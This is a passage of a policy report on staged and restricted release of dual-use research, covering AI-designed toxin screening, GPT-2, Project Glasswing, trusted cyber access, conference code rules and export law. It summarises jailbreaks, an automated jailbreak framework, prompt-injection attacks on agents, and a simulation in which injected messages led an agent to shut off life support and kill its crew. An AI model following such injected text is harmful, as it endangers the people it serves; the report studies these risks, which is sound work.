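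Horvitz and Wittmann held off publishing and recruited Jacob Beal of RTX BBN, a company that makes screening software, and specialists from other companies in the field. Horvitz also asked Microsoft's security staff how they handle unknown software flaws, and the group adopted their routine, a form of coordinated disclosure. The group kept the discovery confidential while it developed updates for the screening tools and saw them deployed. The paper appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, about two years after Horvitz first raised the question. By comparison, Google Project Zero gives software vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details.

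Beal's group also needed a rule for deciding whom to tell. They reasoned that anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours was already close enough to the problem to be told. Such a person gained almost nothing from hearing about it and might help with the repair. The rule is a practical use of uplift, but it is based only on ability, and someone able to repeat the work could still have bad intentions.

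### How well the repair worked

The full study covered more than 75,000 variants of dangerous proteins and four commercial screening systems, according to heise online's *Study*. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) found in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* that existing tools could not reliably detect the rewritten sequences before the repair. After the repair, the tools caught 97% of the variants judged most dangerous, and GlobalSpec notes that the other 3% still got through.

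Neither the paper's abstract nor Microsoft's account gives the earlier detection rate, so it is unclear how much the screening improved to reach 97%. The figure also covers only the variants that a computer predicted were most likely to work. The team did not make the proteins for this test, so some of the variants that got through may be harmless. But an attacker can easily generate new variants and needs only one that both passes the screen and works.

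Several of the paper's authors worked for the companies whose products it tested. This gave the team access to real screening systems and to the people who could repair them, but it also meant that the companies helped to evaluate their own repair. Riegler and colleagues released swarm-attack openly partly to avoid that kind of dependence. An outside laboratory could check the evaluation only if it obtained the variants, which the authors did not publish.

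The repair won't last indefinitely, since design tools keep changing. Horvitz says screening will need regular updates, as a computer's operating system does. A harder problem, raised by an expert quoted by the Science Media Centre, is that screening looks for known proteins of concern, while future tools might create dangerous proteins unlike any of them.

### Who can see the withheld material

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, controls access to the study's sensitive data and code. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes the procedure. Applicants give their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether they are legitimate scientists doing relevant work. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, starting with low-risk summaries, so applicants who need only part of it don't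 have to receive everything.

This is close to what the NSABB asked for in 2012. It also separates the gatekeeper from the discoverer, unlike the plan for the worm code, under which applicants would go through the university that built it. The separation is incomplete because Tessa Alexanian, an IBBIS employee, co-wrote the paper. Microsoft reportedly gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for storing and distributing the material. Controlling access requires funding for as long as the material stays dangerous, which an academic team with a three-year grant could hardly promise.

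There appears to be no public record of how many people have applied, how many IBBIS has refused or how long decisions take. Microsoft presents the arrangement as a model that *Science* now recognises for sensitive research, but so far there is more evidence for its design than for how it works in practice. A few annual figures would show whether the committee gives access to qualified people its members don't know, or mostly to people they do. The figures would also be useful to others, since *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Butchello, 2026) proposes access tiers for the design tools themselves.

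### Whether the companies apply the fix

A repair protects the public only if DNA companies use it. Screening in the United States began as voluntary, and the government first issued guidance in 2010. On 5 November 2026 the government issued a policy that requires federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from approved suppliers, which must check customers and orders. The deadline is 13 July 2027 for DNA and 11 October 2027 for machines that make it in the laboratory.

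Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change real progress, according to the *China Science Daily* report *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). But the policy does not cover buyers who receive no federal funding, and Gronvall pointed out that it leaves out machines already in use. The government has also not given the agency in charge enough money for the work.

Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set out goals that suggest how much supplier screening still has to improve. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% of suppliers to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. It also wants disclosures to stay vague enough that nobody can easily work out which suppliers would let a bad order through. Researchers who test swarms against real platforms will also have to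 decide how much to disclose. A public ranking of shopping sites by how many fraudsters they miss would help customers and put pressure on the worst sites, but it would also help fraudsters choose which sites to target.

### How biology differs from swarm simulation

The worst outcome is far larger in biology. An airborne flu virus could kill millions and would go on spreading after the person who released it had stopped, so the NSABB allowed for cases in which "no amount of potential benefits can justify the risks". Losses from fraud by a swarm add up victim by victim, which gives banks and platforms some chance to notice and respond before the total becomes enormous. A self-copying worm is closer to the virus, and a campaign that swings an election may be too, because the result is hard to undo. Ricin does not pass from person to person, yet the toxin study got a more careful release than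 the flu papers, mainly because its authors had two years and a willing non-profit.

An attacker with a biology paper still needs a laboratory, materials and practical skill. Horvitz's team stresses that obtaining the DNA is only one step in a long chain, so withholding methods is one barrier among several. Software has fewer barriers. Someone who downloads a swarm's coordination code may need only a model, some accounts and a few days to adapt it, so withholding the code provides a larger share of the public's protection. But the code is also easier to rebuild, so that protection may last months, whereas withholding a difficult laboratory technique could delay attackers for years.

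Defences against a new virus take a long time to develop. The first Covid-19 vaccines reached the public about eleven months after scientists released the virus's genetic sequence, and that was exceptionally fast. A social network can change how it ranks posts in a day. A short delay before publication is therefore more useful for a swarm simulator than for a flu paper, provided the platform uses the time. Unlike a virus, however, attackers can learn about a defence and change their tactics, as the fraudsters in MAFF-Bench did after each round of bans.

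The toxin study's sequence of testing, updating and retesting depended on every DNA order having to pass through screening software. Only a few companies supplied that software, they could install the same kind of update, and the team could rerun the test to see whether it had worked. Agent swarms pass through social networks, shops, banks and model developers, which share no filter. A research team could still follow the procedure on a single platform by testing its detector before and after the staff change it, but the result would not show whether any other platform was protected.

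## Staged and restricted release of AI models, from GPT-2 to Claude Mythos

The toxin study was held back for about two years while companies updated their screening software. AI developers have similarly delayed models or limited who can use them to give others time to prepare. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic did it with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026.

### GPT-2 in four steps

GPT-2 was a language model that continued whatever text a user gave it, often for several coherent paragraphs. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of four versions, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse on social media. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI released the rest over nine months.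 The table gives each version's size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| 2019 | Parameters | Published with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The announcement |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the staged release |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and a detector |

Between releases, OpenAI monitored public forums, including some with a history of organising disinformation and hate campaigns. It saw people discussing misuse but found no sign that they were writing code for it, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attribute the discussion to press coverage of the announcement. They acknowledge that the monitoring could have missed states and skilled criminals.

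Four outside institutions studied GPT-2 under agreements that took a long time to negotiate. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University had GPT-2 continue a real New York Times story and asked people whether the result was credible. People found hand-picked texts from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two largest versions about 75% of the time, similar to real articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, credibility improved less from the 774-million version to the largest one than from the 355-million version to the 774-million one, so the last release probably added less risk than the one before it. The Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on four collections of extremist writing and found that it could produce consistent text in each ideology. The partners' work showed that GPT-2 could do much of what OpenAI feared, but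 the monitoring found nobody using it that way.

The sample texts published in May let outsiders work on detecting text from the largest version of GPT-2 six months before they could run it. These samples were useful because detectors trained on text from a small version did worse on text from a larger one. By November, OpenAI's detector recognised text from the largest version with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI published the detector but acknowledged that it could also help people evade detection.

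Meanwhile, other people were rebuilding GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, made a copy but decided not to publish it after talking to researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a similar model in August, partly to show that it was feasible. Secrecy had therefore delayed the release of such a model by about six months, and Solaiman and colleagues concluded that withholding the largest version could no longer stop a motivated person from getting one.

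The policy set off a debate, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Some critics thought OpenAI had overstated the danger. The lack of visible misuse during the delay fits their view, but the delay itself may have prevented misuse. No major campaign using GPT-2 seems to have come to light after the delay ended in November either, so the critics were probably right about this model.

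Other critics objected that a company accountable to nobody was deciding who could study its work. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. When the developer chooses auditors, they may worry about losing access if they publish something unflattering, and a board would remove that pressure.

Leaks can also cut a staged release short. In 2022 Stability AI let people use its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on a server before releasing the weights, the file of parameters that lets anyone run a model. The weights leaked 12 days later.

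### Grover and the case for releasing the generator

In 2019, Rowan Zellers and colleagues at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington built Grover, a model similar to GPT-2 that writes fake news. They found that the largest version could recognise text from Grover models with 92% accuracy, and argued that this supported releasing large generators, since defenders could use them as detectors. Supporters of open attack simulators make a similar argument.

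OpenAI's results weakened this argument. Its best detector used RoBERTa, which does not generate text, and RoBERTa consistently beat a GPT-2 model of equivalent capacity at detection. When Middlebury tested Grover on the versions of GPT-2 trained on extremist writing, Grover caught only a small share of their text. However, it almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so a platform would have reason to suspect an account if Grover flagged even 1% or 2% of its posts. This supports judging accounts by their whole record, as the monitor in MAFF-Bench does.

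In practice, the Grover team was nearly as cautious as OpenAI. It analysed possible threats, gave some researchers early access and released its model in steps. The two disagreed mainly over whether defenders needed the generator itself or only examples of its output. OpenAI's experience suggests that examples were enough for detection.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not offer to the public. The model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a plan to give defenders the model first. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software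 also received access.

Partners could use the model to look for flaws in their own software and in open-source code, and agreed to share what they learned as far as they could. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $125 per million output tokens. The model stayed on servers run by Anthropic and large cloud companies, so Anthropic could end a partner's access.

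Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing in June, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). It estimated that a major attack on most of the partners could affect more than 100 million people. Giving priority to such organisations is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it leaves small organisations waiting for their suppliers to fix vulnerabilities.

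Anthropic then loosened the restrictions in steps. Claude Fable 5 was a public version that blocked hacking work that could help attackers as well as defenders. In August, Anthropic let business customers use the newer Claude Mythos 5 to scan their code and suggest patches, but not give the model their own instructions. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that direct access carries the most risk because a malicious user can steer the model, whereas a patch is much harder to misuse. In October, Anthropic opened three levels of access to security teams that apply. Unlike OpenAI, which had released GPT-2 one size at a time, Anthropic gradually allowed more uses of much the same model.

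### OpenAI's trusted access

OpenAI sells its main models to everyone but varies what they will do depending on the user. In April 2026 it expanded its Trusted Access for Cyber programme to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. By May there were three levels of access, which OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates with a flaw that was already public. Ordinary GPT-5.5 refuses to write an exploit for the flaw. For a vetted defender, the same model writes the exploit but refuses to run it against a live server. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a smaller group protecting critical infrastructure, writes the exploit and runs it against a live server.

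OpenAI intended GPT-5.5-Cyber to refuse less than GPT-5.5, but not to be much more capable. Protection therefore depends on checking users, securing their accounts and watching for misuse. OpenAI says wider access will require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. The attackers who used Cairn told their models that every job was authorised. Vetting accounts makes that lie riskier for the user, but it doesn't prove that they own a particular server.

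In September OpenAI similarly planned to release its Astra model broadly but initially limit the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The company also warned that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work. Those interruptions would affect defenders who haven't been vetted.

### How soon others caught up

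In April AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish its 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. By 30 April OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had already released to the public with safeguards, had also finished the attack in 2 of 10 attempts. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in a May retest, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3.

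Anthropic's lead over its closest rival therefore lasted only weeks. But OpenAI could refuse requests and close accounts, so attackers had less freedom than a downloaded model would have given them. The time until an equally capable open-weight model appears matters more, because users can remove its safeguards and run it in private.

In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, had hacking abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. In October, *Open-weight models*, from the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months.

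| Measure | Model that caught up | Level it matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing AISI's 32-step attack | GPT-5.5 (closed) | Mythos Preview | Under a month |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 (open) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| AISI's network attacks | GLM-5.2 (open) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch AI's combined hacking score | GLM-5.3 (open) | Best closed models of the time | 6–7 months |

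A gap of six or seven months from April would put an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview in October or November 2026. In June, Anthropic forecast that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months. Both estimates are uncertain. AISI warns that past gaps don't show whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. Its test networks also have no active defenders.

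These gaps also measure how long other developers take to catch up, which they would have to do whether or not Anthropic restricted its model. The restriction determined whether attackers could use Mythos Preview itself in the meantime. In June Anthropic said that no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release, so selling access openly in April could have let some attackers use the model during those months.

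When open models catch up, their safeguards do little to prevent misuse. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking tasks in a test by SaferAI, a non-profit. Price isn't much of an obstacle either. AISI estimated that a long attack run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

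On 14 August, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how vetted security partners tested the model during that time, after which Z.ai released the weights for anyone to use. Epoch AI later used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for six releases of the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the updates, at about $1,000 per release. Two weeks of testing could not have removed that danger, which returns whenever a developer publishes a fix before shipping it.

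Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had made restricting Mythos pointless. That is right if the aim is to keep hacking ability from criminals permanently. But Anthropic's stated aim was to give defenders a head start, and a few months' lead has some value if defenders use it.

### The June suspension

In June, the US government imposed a much blunter restriction, ordering Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the company announced on 12 June that it had disabled both models for all customers. Anthropic understood the cause to be a jailbreak that essentially asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws, a request that defenders also make every day.

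Riegler and colleagues report that the government lifted the order on 30 June, after CAISI had tested the safeguards and judged them "extraordinarily strong". Anthropic had to meet conditions on detecting security risks, working on standards and reporting malicious activity. It then restored access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations.

The suspension lasted less than three weeks and shut out defenders along with any attackers. There is no public evidence that anyone fixed a flaw because of it. It led to a government test of the safeguards, but CAISI could presumably have run one without suspending everyone's access.

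The dispute also showed that there was no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4 based on how much ability they add, how many tasks they help with, how easily someone could turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. A jailbreak scores zero if a public tool would give an equivalent result in reasonable time without extra expert help. A score of zero would have been a strong argument against the June order. A simulator's authors need to make the same comparison with publicly available alternatives.

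### Publishing cryptographic findings

Anthropic has also had to decide when to publish what its models discover. In July 2026, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption method. Neither attack affected systems in use. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*, Anthropic told the US government and industry partners before publishing the attacks.

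Publishing these attacks carried little immediate risk, but a serious weakness in an encryption method already in use would be harder to handle. Replacing the method can take years, because banks, phones and government systems must all change to something compatible. That is a reason to keep the details secret for longer than with most software flaws, but the organisations that must replace the method can't start until somebody tells them about the weakness.

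Repeating a finding is also much cheaper than training a model. The AES attack took Mythos Preview three days and about $100,000 of computing, though people then spent several hundred hours checking the results. Another developer with an equally good model could search for the same weaknesses, so withholding such a finding may not keep it from others for long.

### What the time bought

Delaying GPT-2's release led to research and better detectors, but there is no evidence that it prevented any harm. There is more evidence of benefit from Glasswing. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison doesn't account for how much harder Mozilla looked the second time, but attackers can no longer use those flaws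 against anyone who has installed the update.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model considered serious. Several said they were finding bugs over ten times faster. Fixes came much more slowly in open-source projects. By the same date, their overloaded maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

The count of serious flaws is probably too high as well. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared ratings for open-source flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity also identified 18 flaws that other people had found and patched before Anthropic reported them.

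Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and objected that Anthropic withheld the details needed to check its claims. Anthropic had already defended withholding such details, saying that information about unpatched flaws would put users at risk. That is a good reason to withhold technical descriptions, but a company can still publish consistent totals. By Garrity's count, Anthropic's ledger showed 202 fixed flaws while its dashboard showed 421.

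It is harder to measure whether Glasswing also trained defenders, and nobody has published a before-and-after test of how well partners withstand attacks. Partners did learn to run the model at scale, and Anthropic began offering its tools and instructions to other security teams on request. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that in August both companies backed an open letter urging organisations to use what it called the "defenders' window".

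The restriction also did not stop attackers who were satisfied with weaker models, such as those who ran ARTEX and Cairn on cheap Chinese models.

### Why a simulator buys less time

Only a few companies have the computing power and expert staff to train a model like Mythos Preview. Even so, its closest rival caught up in weeks, and open-weight developers have typically needed about half a year. A simulator is much easier to reproduce. MAFF-Bench runs on models that anyone can obtain and on OASIS, which is already public, and its paper includes the attackers' prompts. A competent programmer with a coding agent could probably build something similar in days or weeks. Withholding only the code would have delayed others by about that long, far less than the delay Anthropic gained by withholding a model.

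The delay would be longer if the paper leaves out the hard parts. Guan and colleagues removed most of their worm's tools and decision process from the published account, and Simula's team needed months to design swarm-attack. Results that were expensive to produce can also be worth withholding, even when the code is not. If a swarm has learned an effective strategy over thousands of runs on a costly model, someone who rebuilds the simulator still has to pay for those runs to find the strategy.

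Without relying on a long delay, a simulator team could publish checked logs before releasing its attacking agents, just as OpenAI published GPT-2's output before releasing the larger models. The logs should include runs with strong models, because OpenAI's detectors did worse when trained only on output from small ones.

The other feature is Anthropic's August arrangement, in which customers receive the result of a scan but cannot direct the model. A simulator team could run its swarm on its own servers, let a platform submit a detector, and return a score with a description of what the detector missed. Unlike recorded logs, the swarm could adapt to each detector during the test. The team would have to pay for the computing and keep submitted detectors confidential, but even a platform with no security researchers could test its defences.

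## The rules researchers face from conferences, code hosts and law

Researchers who build attack simulators answer mainly to conference reviewers, the company that hosts their code and, in some cases, export officials. US biologists with federal funding, by contrast, must follow a government policy on which experiments they may run. Some conferences expect authors to publish their code, so a team that keeps its swarm on its own servers and returns only scores may have difficulty when it submits a paper.

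### Open science and ethics at USENIX Security

USENIX Security is one of the main academic conferences on computer security. For the 2026 meeting, USENIX required every paper to include an appendix on open science and another on ethics, two requirements that could conflict.

The open-science rule required authors to share the code and data needed to judge a paper when they submitted it, or explain why they were withholding any of it. One accepted reason, "to prevent adversarial methods from being used adversarially before defenses are deployed", closely fits attack simulators. The wording suggests a delay more than permanent secrecy, and a delay suits a software flaw better than a swarm that fakes popular support.

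In the ethics appendix, authors had to list everyone the work might affect, describe the possible harms, and give separate justifications for doing the research and for publishing it. USENIX told them that not publishing is sometimes the most ethical choice, and that neither a university ethics board's approval nor precedent in earlier papers is enough. The short ethics statement in the MAFF-Bench paper, which doesn't discuss whether the code would help a fraudster, would probably not have met these requirements.

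Under USENIX's call for artifacts, authors who wanted an exemption from sharing code had to persuade the reviewers that it was justified. If they failed, they had to share the material or lose their paper's acceptance. An exemption for one part did not cover the rest, so a team with dangerous coordination code would still have had to publish its detectors and simulated platform. USENIX suggested putting sensitive material in a separate repository on an archive such as Zenodo, where authors can approve requests for access. Authors who also restricted harmless material would lose their acceptance.

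Personal websites and GitHub did not count as permanent archives. Researchers who released an open simulator therefore had to promise to keep it available even if somebody misused it. Losing the option to withdraw it mattered less than it might seem, because withdrawing ARTEX had achieved little.

Outside reviewers can check code that researchers don't release. At least two members of USENIX's artifact committee examine each submission confidentially, and they can certify that the software works and reproduces the paper's results. Such a review could have answered many of the doubts about the computer worm without releasing its code, if the reviewers had a safe place to run it.

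For 2027, USENIX has made the ethics appendix optional, though it strongly encourages one and reviewers can still reject a paper on ethical grounds. The open-science appendix remains compulsory. Authors may now cite "adversarial risk" as a reason to show material to reviewers but not the public. This is a sensible improvement, because in 2026 anything authors supplied with the paper generally had to stay public. But authors who release everything can now skip the ethics discussion, while those who withhold material must still justify doing so in writing.

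### NeurIPS and ICLR

Code is optional in the main track of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. Under a long-standing rule in its standard checklist, reviewers cannot reject a paper simply for lacking code, unless the code is central to the contribution, as with a new benchmark.

In its 2026 track for evaluations and datasets, NeurIPS required code whenever a paper's main contribution was "a reusable executable artifact", such as a benchmark suite, an evaluation environment or a software tool. An attack simulator clearly fits that description. Reviewers had to be able to get the code without asking the authors, who had to make it public by the deadline for the final version. The chairs could reject without review any paper that broke these rules.

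The call for papers has no exemption for dangerous code. But NeurIPS accepts that some institutions host datasets behind an access check for ethical reasons, so a team might be able to restrict its logs. Restricting the attacking agents would be harder to reconcile with the rule. The simplest way to avoid the rule is to submit to the main track and present a finding about collusion as the contribution and the simulator as the method. Whether authors must publish the same software can therefore depend on how they describe their paper.

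By contrast, NeurIPS tells researchers in its code of ethics to say whether their work could facilitate theft, fraud or the impersonation of public figures, and to release models with a high risk of misuse under safeguards that allow "controlled use". The release clause mentions models but not the harness around them. If researchers violate the code, the conference can revoke their paper's published status, inform their institutions and restrict their future participation.

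ICLR, where the MAFF-Bench paper appeared, encourages but does not require authors to submit code. The ethics statement was also optional in 2026, although ICLR's suggested topics included potentially harmful methods and applications. Ren, Zheng and colleagues therefore seem to have broken no rule by not discussing the release decision. For 2027, ICLR requires authors to state how they used AI but still only recommends an ethics statement.

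These rules make releasing code easier than withholding it for researchers who need a publication. Open code meets the rules of all three conferences, and at USENIX it can also win an award. Researchers who withhold code have to persuade reviewers to accept that decision, and those reviewers can reject the paper. Conferences are much worse at preventing harmful releases than at encouraging open code, because researchers can post a preprint and its code months before any reviewer reads them. Rejecting the paper then affects the researchers' careers but doesn't remove the code.

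### How three recent papers justified release

Three security papers from 2026 show what researchers write when they publish attack software. *AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) presents a framework for testing AI systems and uses it to run an automated jailbreak on nine language models. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tests 16 attacks on OpenClaw, a popular open-source assistant that can use its owner's files and accounts, and on three similar agents. All 16 worked on OpenClaw. *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked* (Habdank, 2026) simulates a lunar base where an AI agent must keep four crew members alive. Habdank attached misleading messages to the data the agent had to read, and in 35 of 720 runs the agent switched off life support and left it off until the whole crew had died.

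| Paper | Shared | Held back | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lempinen and colleagues | Framework, jailbreak test, reports of the test runs | Nothing mentioned | Without public tools, only attackers would have sophisticated ones |
| Pirch and colleagues | Test framework, all attack cases, set-up instructions, once the paper is accepted | Nothing after acceptance | The attacks are already known, and the benefit to security outweighs the risk |
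| Habdank | Modified simulator, attack scripts, 720 recorded runs | Credentials and identities | Others can audit how the agents behaved |

None of the three measures how much an attacker would gain. Lempinen et al. and Pirch et al. assert that the benefits outweigh this gain. In the ethics statement, Habdank notes that all the harm was simulated but doesn't discuss misuse of the scripts.

Pirch and colleagues come closest to an argument about uplift, because they say earlier research had documented the attack methods. They also told the developers of all four agents about the flaws. However, a tested collection of attacks that runs against four named products may save an attacker work even when each method is public. The release date also depends on when a conference or journal accepts the paper, which is unrelated to when the developers fix the flaws.

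Lempinen and colleagues had figures that bear on the question but did not use them in their ethics discussion. Their test has a second language model rewrite the attack as the conversation develops. By the team's own manual check, 108 of 225 attempts produced harmful instructions with this second model and 19 without it. The second model therefore accounted for most of the successful attacks, at least against the nine models tested. To estimate uplift, they would have had to compare it with other public jailbreak tools, which they could have done with the same test. The published reports include conversation logs, so they presumably contain the kind of response that Riegler and colleagues plan to withhold.

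Habdank's scripts would need rewriting for any real target, and those that had worked on GPT-6's predecessor almost never worked on GPT-6. But in 70 of the 90 runs with a shutdown, the agent acted before the messages had named any equipment. Habdank points out that a filter for dangerous requests would have found nothing to block. An attacker could learn that technique from the scripts, and a defender would need them to test a better filter, so the release decision deserved a paragraph of explanation.

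### GitHub and Hugging Face

GitHub's approach to attack code dates from a dispute in March 2021. Hackers were breaking into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world through newly revealed flaws. Microsoft had issued a fix on 2 March, but many organisations had not installed it. About a week later, a Vietnamese researcher, Nguyen Jang, posted a demonstration exploit on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub removed it within hours, explaining that attackers were using the flaw. Some security researchers objected that Microsoft was suppressing research into its own product even though the patch was already out. Others thought the removal was justified because tens of thousands of servers were exposed.

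GitHub consulted its users and adopted a new policy that June. The policy explicitly permits "dual-use security technologies" and research into vulnerabilities, malware and exploits. It prohibits using GitHub to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm, for instance by having malware download its next component from a repository. In rare cases of widespread abuse, GitHub may temporarily require a login to view the content or, as a last resort, remove it, and the owner can appeal.

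GitHub's policy can allow a hacking agent even if it does a lot of damage elsewhere. The developer of ARTEX took down the original, as ThreatBook later did with the open version of CyberStrikeAI, but the English copy of ARTEX was still on GitHub on 24 November 2026, eleven days after the FBI's notice. That is consistent with the policy, because attackers ran ARTEX from their own servers and did not need GitHub to deliver the attack. A fraud simulator that runs in a closed environment is even more clearly allowed.

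Hugging Face lets the owner of a model or dataset repository "gate" it, so that visitors can read the description but must log in and share their username and email address before downloading the files. The owner can also ask for other details, such as the applicant's employer and intended use. Hugging Face grants access automatically by default, but the owner can choose to approve each request and can revoke access later. NeurIPS includes Hugging Face among its preferred hosts for datasets.

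The gate is free and takes minutes to set up, which suits a small team. It provides much less protection than the committee that controls the toxin study's data, because an email address is weak evidence of identity and the owner has to do any vetting. An unmonitored gate with automatic approval is close to open release, though it does record which accounts downloaded the files.

### Export controls on intrusion software

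The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to put under export control. In December 2013, amid concern about companies selling surveillance tools to repressive governments, the members added controls related to "intrusion software". They defined this as software designed to avoid detection by a device's monitoring tools, or to defeat its protections, in order to take or change data or make a program run instructions supplied from outside.

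The controls cover products specially designed to generate, deliver or command intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not intrusion software itself. Security researchers worried most about the technology control, because sending a detailed report of a flaw to a software company abroad might need a licence. When the US government proposed rules to implement the controls in 2015, it received hundreds of mostly critical comments and went back to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or for responding to a cyber incident. Disclosure here means communicating with the people responsible for fixing a flaw or coordinating the repair, so it does not cover a general release.

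A separate exemption covers software and technology in the public domain, meaning that people can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on. This exemption works against cautious teams, because posting attack code for everybody normally takes it outside the controls, while giving it only to vetted foreign researchers who promise not to share it may require a licence. The US government had the same problem when it tried to share the bird flu methods with selected laboratories.

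Most swarm simulators probably fall outside the definition, because an agent that fools a moderator or a shopper does not defeat a device's protections. The worm that Guan and colleagues built is more likely to meet it, so their plan for vetted access may involve export paperwork whenever an applicant works outside Canada.

Wassenaar has no enforcement powers, and each member applies the list through its own law. The European Union applies it through its dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821. Anyone sending a listed item out of the EU needs authorisation from a national authority, and sending it electronically counts as an export. The regulation also covers some unlisted surveillance tools, if the exporter knows or the authority warns that a buyer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. Member states set the penalties. In the United States, the Commerce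 Department enforces the controls, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

### Harness builders under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems and the general-purpose models inside them. It assigns duties to roles such as the provider, who develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and the deployer, who uses it. Riegler and colleagues argue that none of these roles clearly fits a person who builds a harness that makes someone else's open model dangerous.

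They think EU law already contains the principle for a new role, since it tends to give responsibility to whoever controls the result. Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer is responsible for the security of a finished product even if it includes open-source parts written by others. But under the European Commission's 2025 guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Building a harness involves no training, so it can't reach that threshold.

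Riegler and colleagues give three reasons why the Act may not already cover harness builders, even though anyone who "puts into service" an AI system is a provider. First, a team may use a harness only for its own tests and so never put anything on the market or into service. Second, the rule on substantial modification assumes that a high-risk system is already on the market, and it is unclear whether an open general-purpose model counts as one. Third, the duties for general-purpose models fall on the model's developer, while companies that build on the model have lighter duties, mostly about information.

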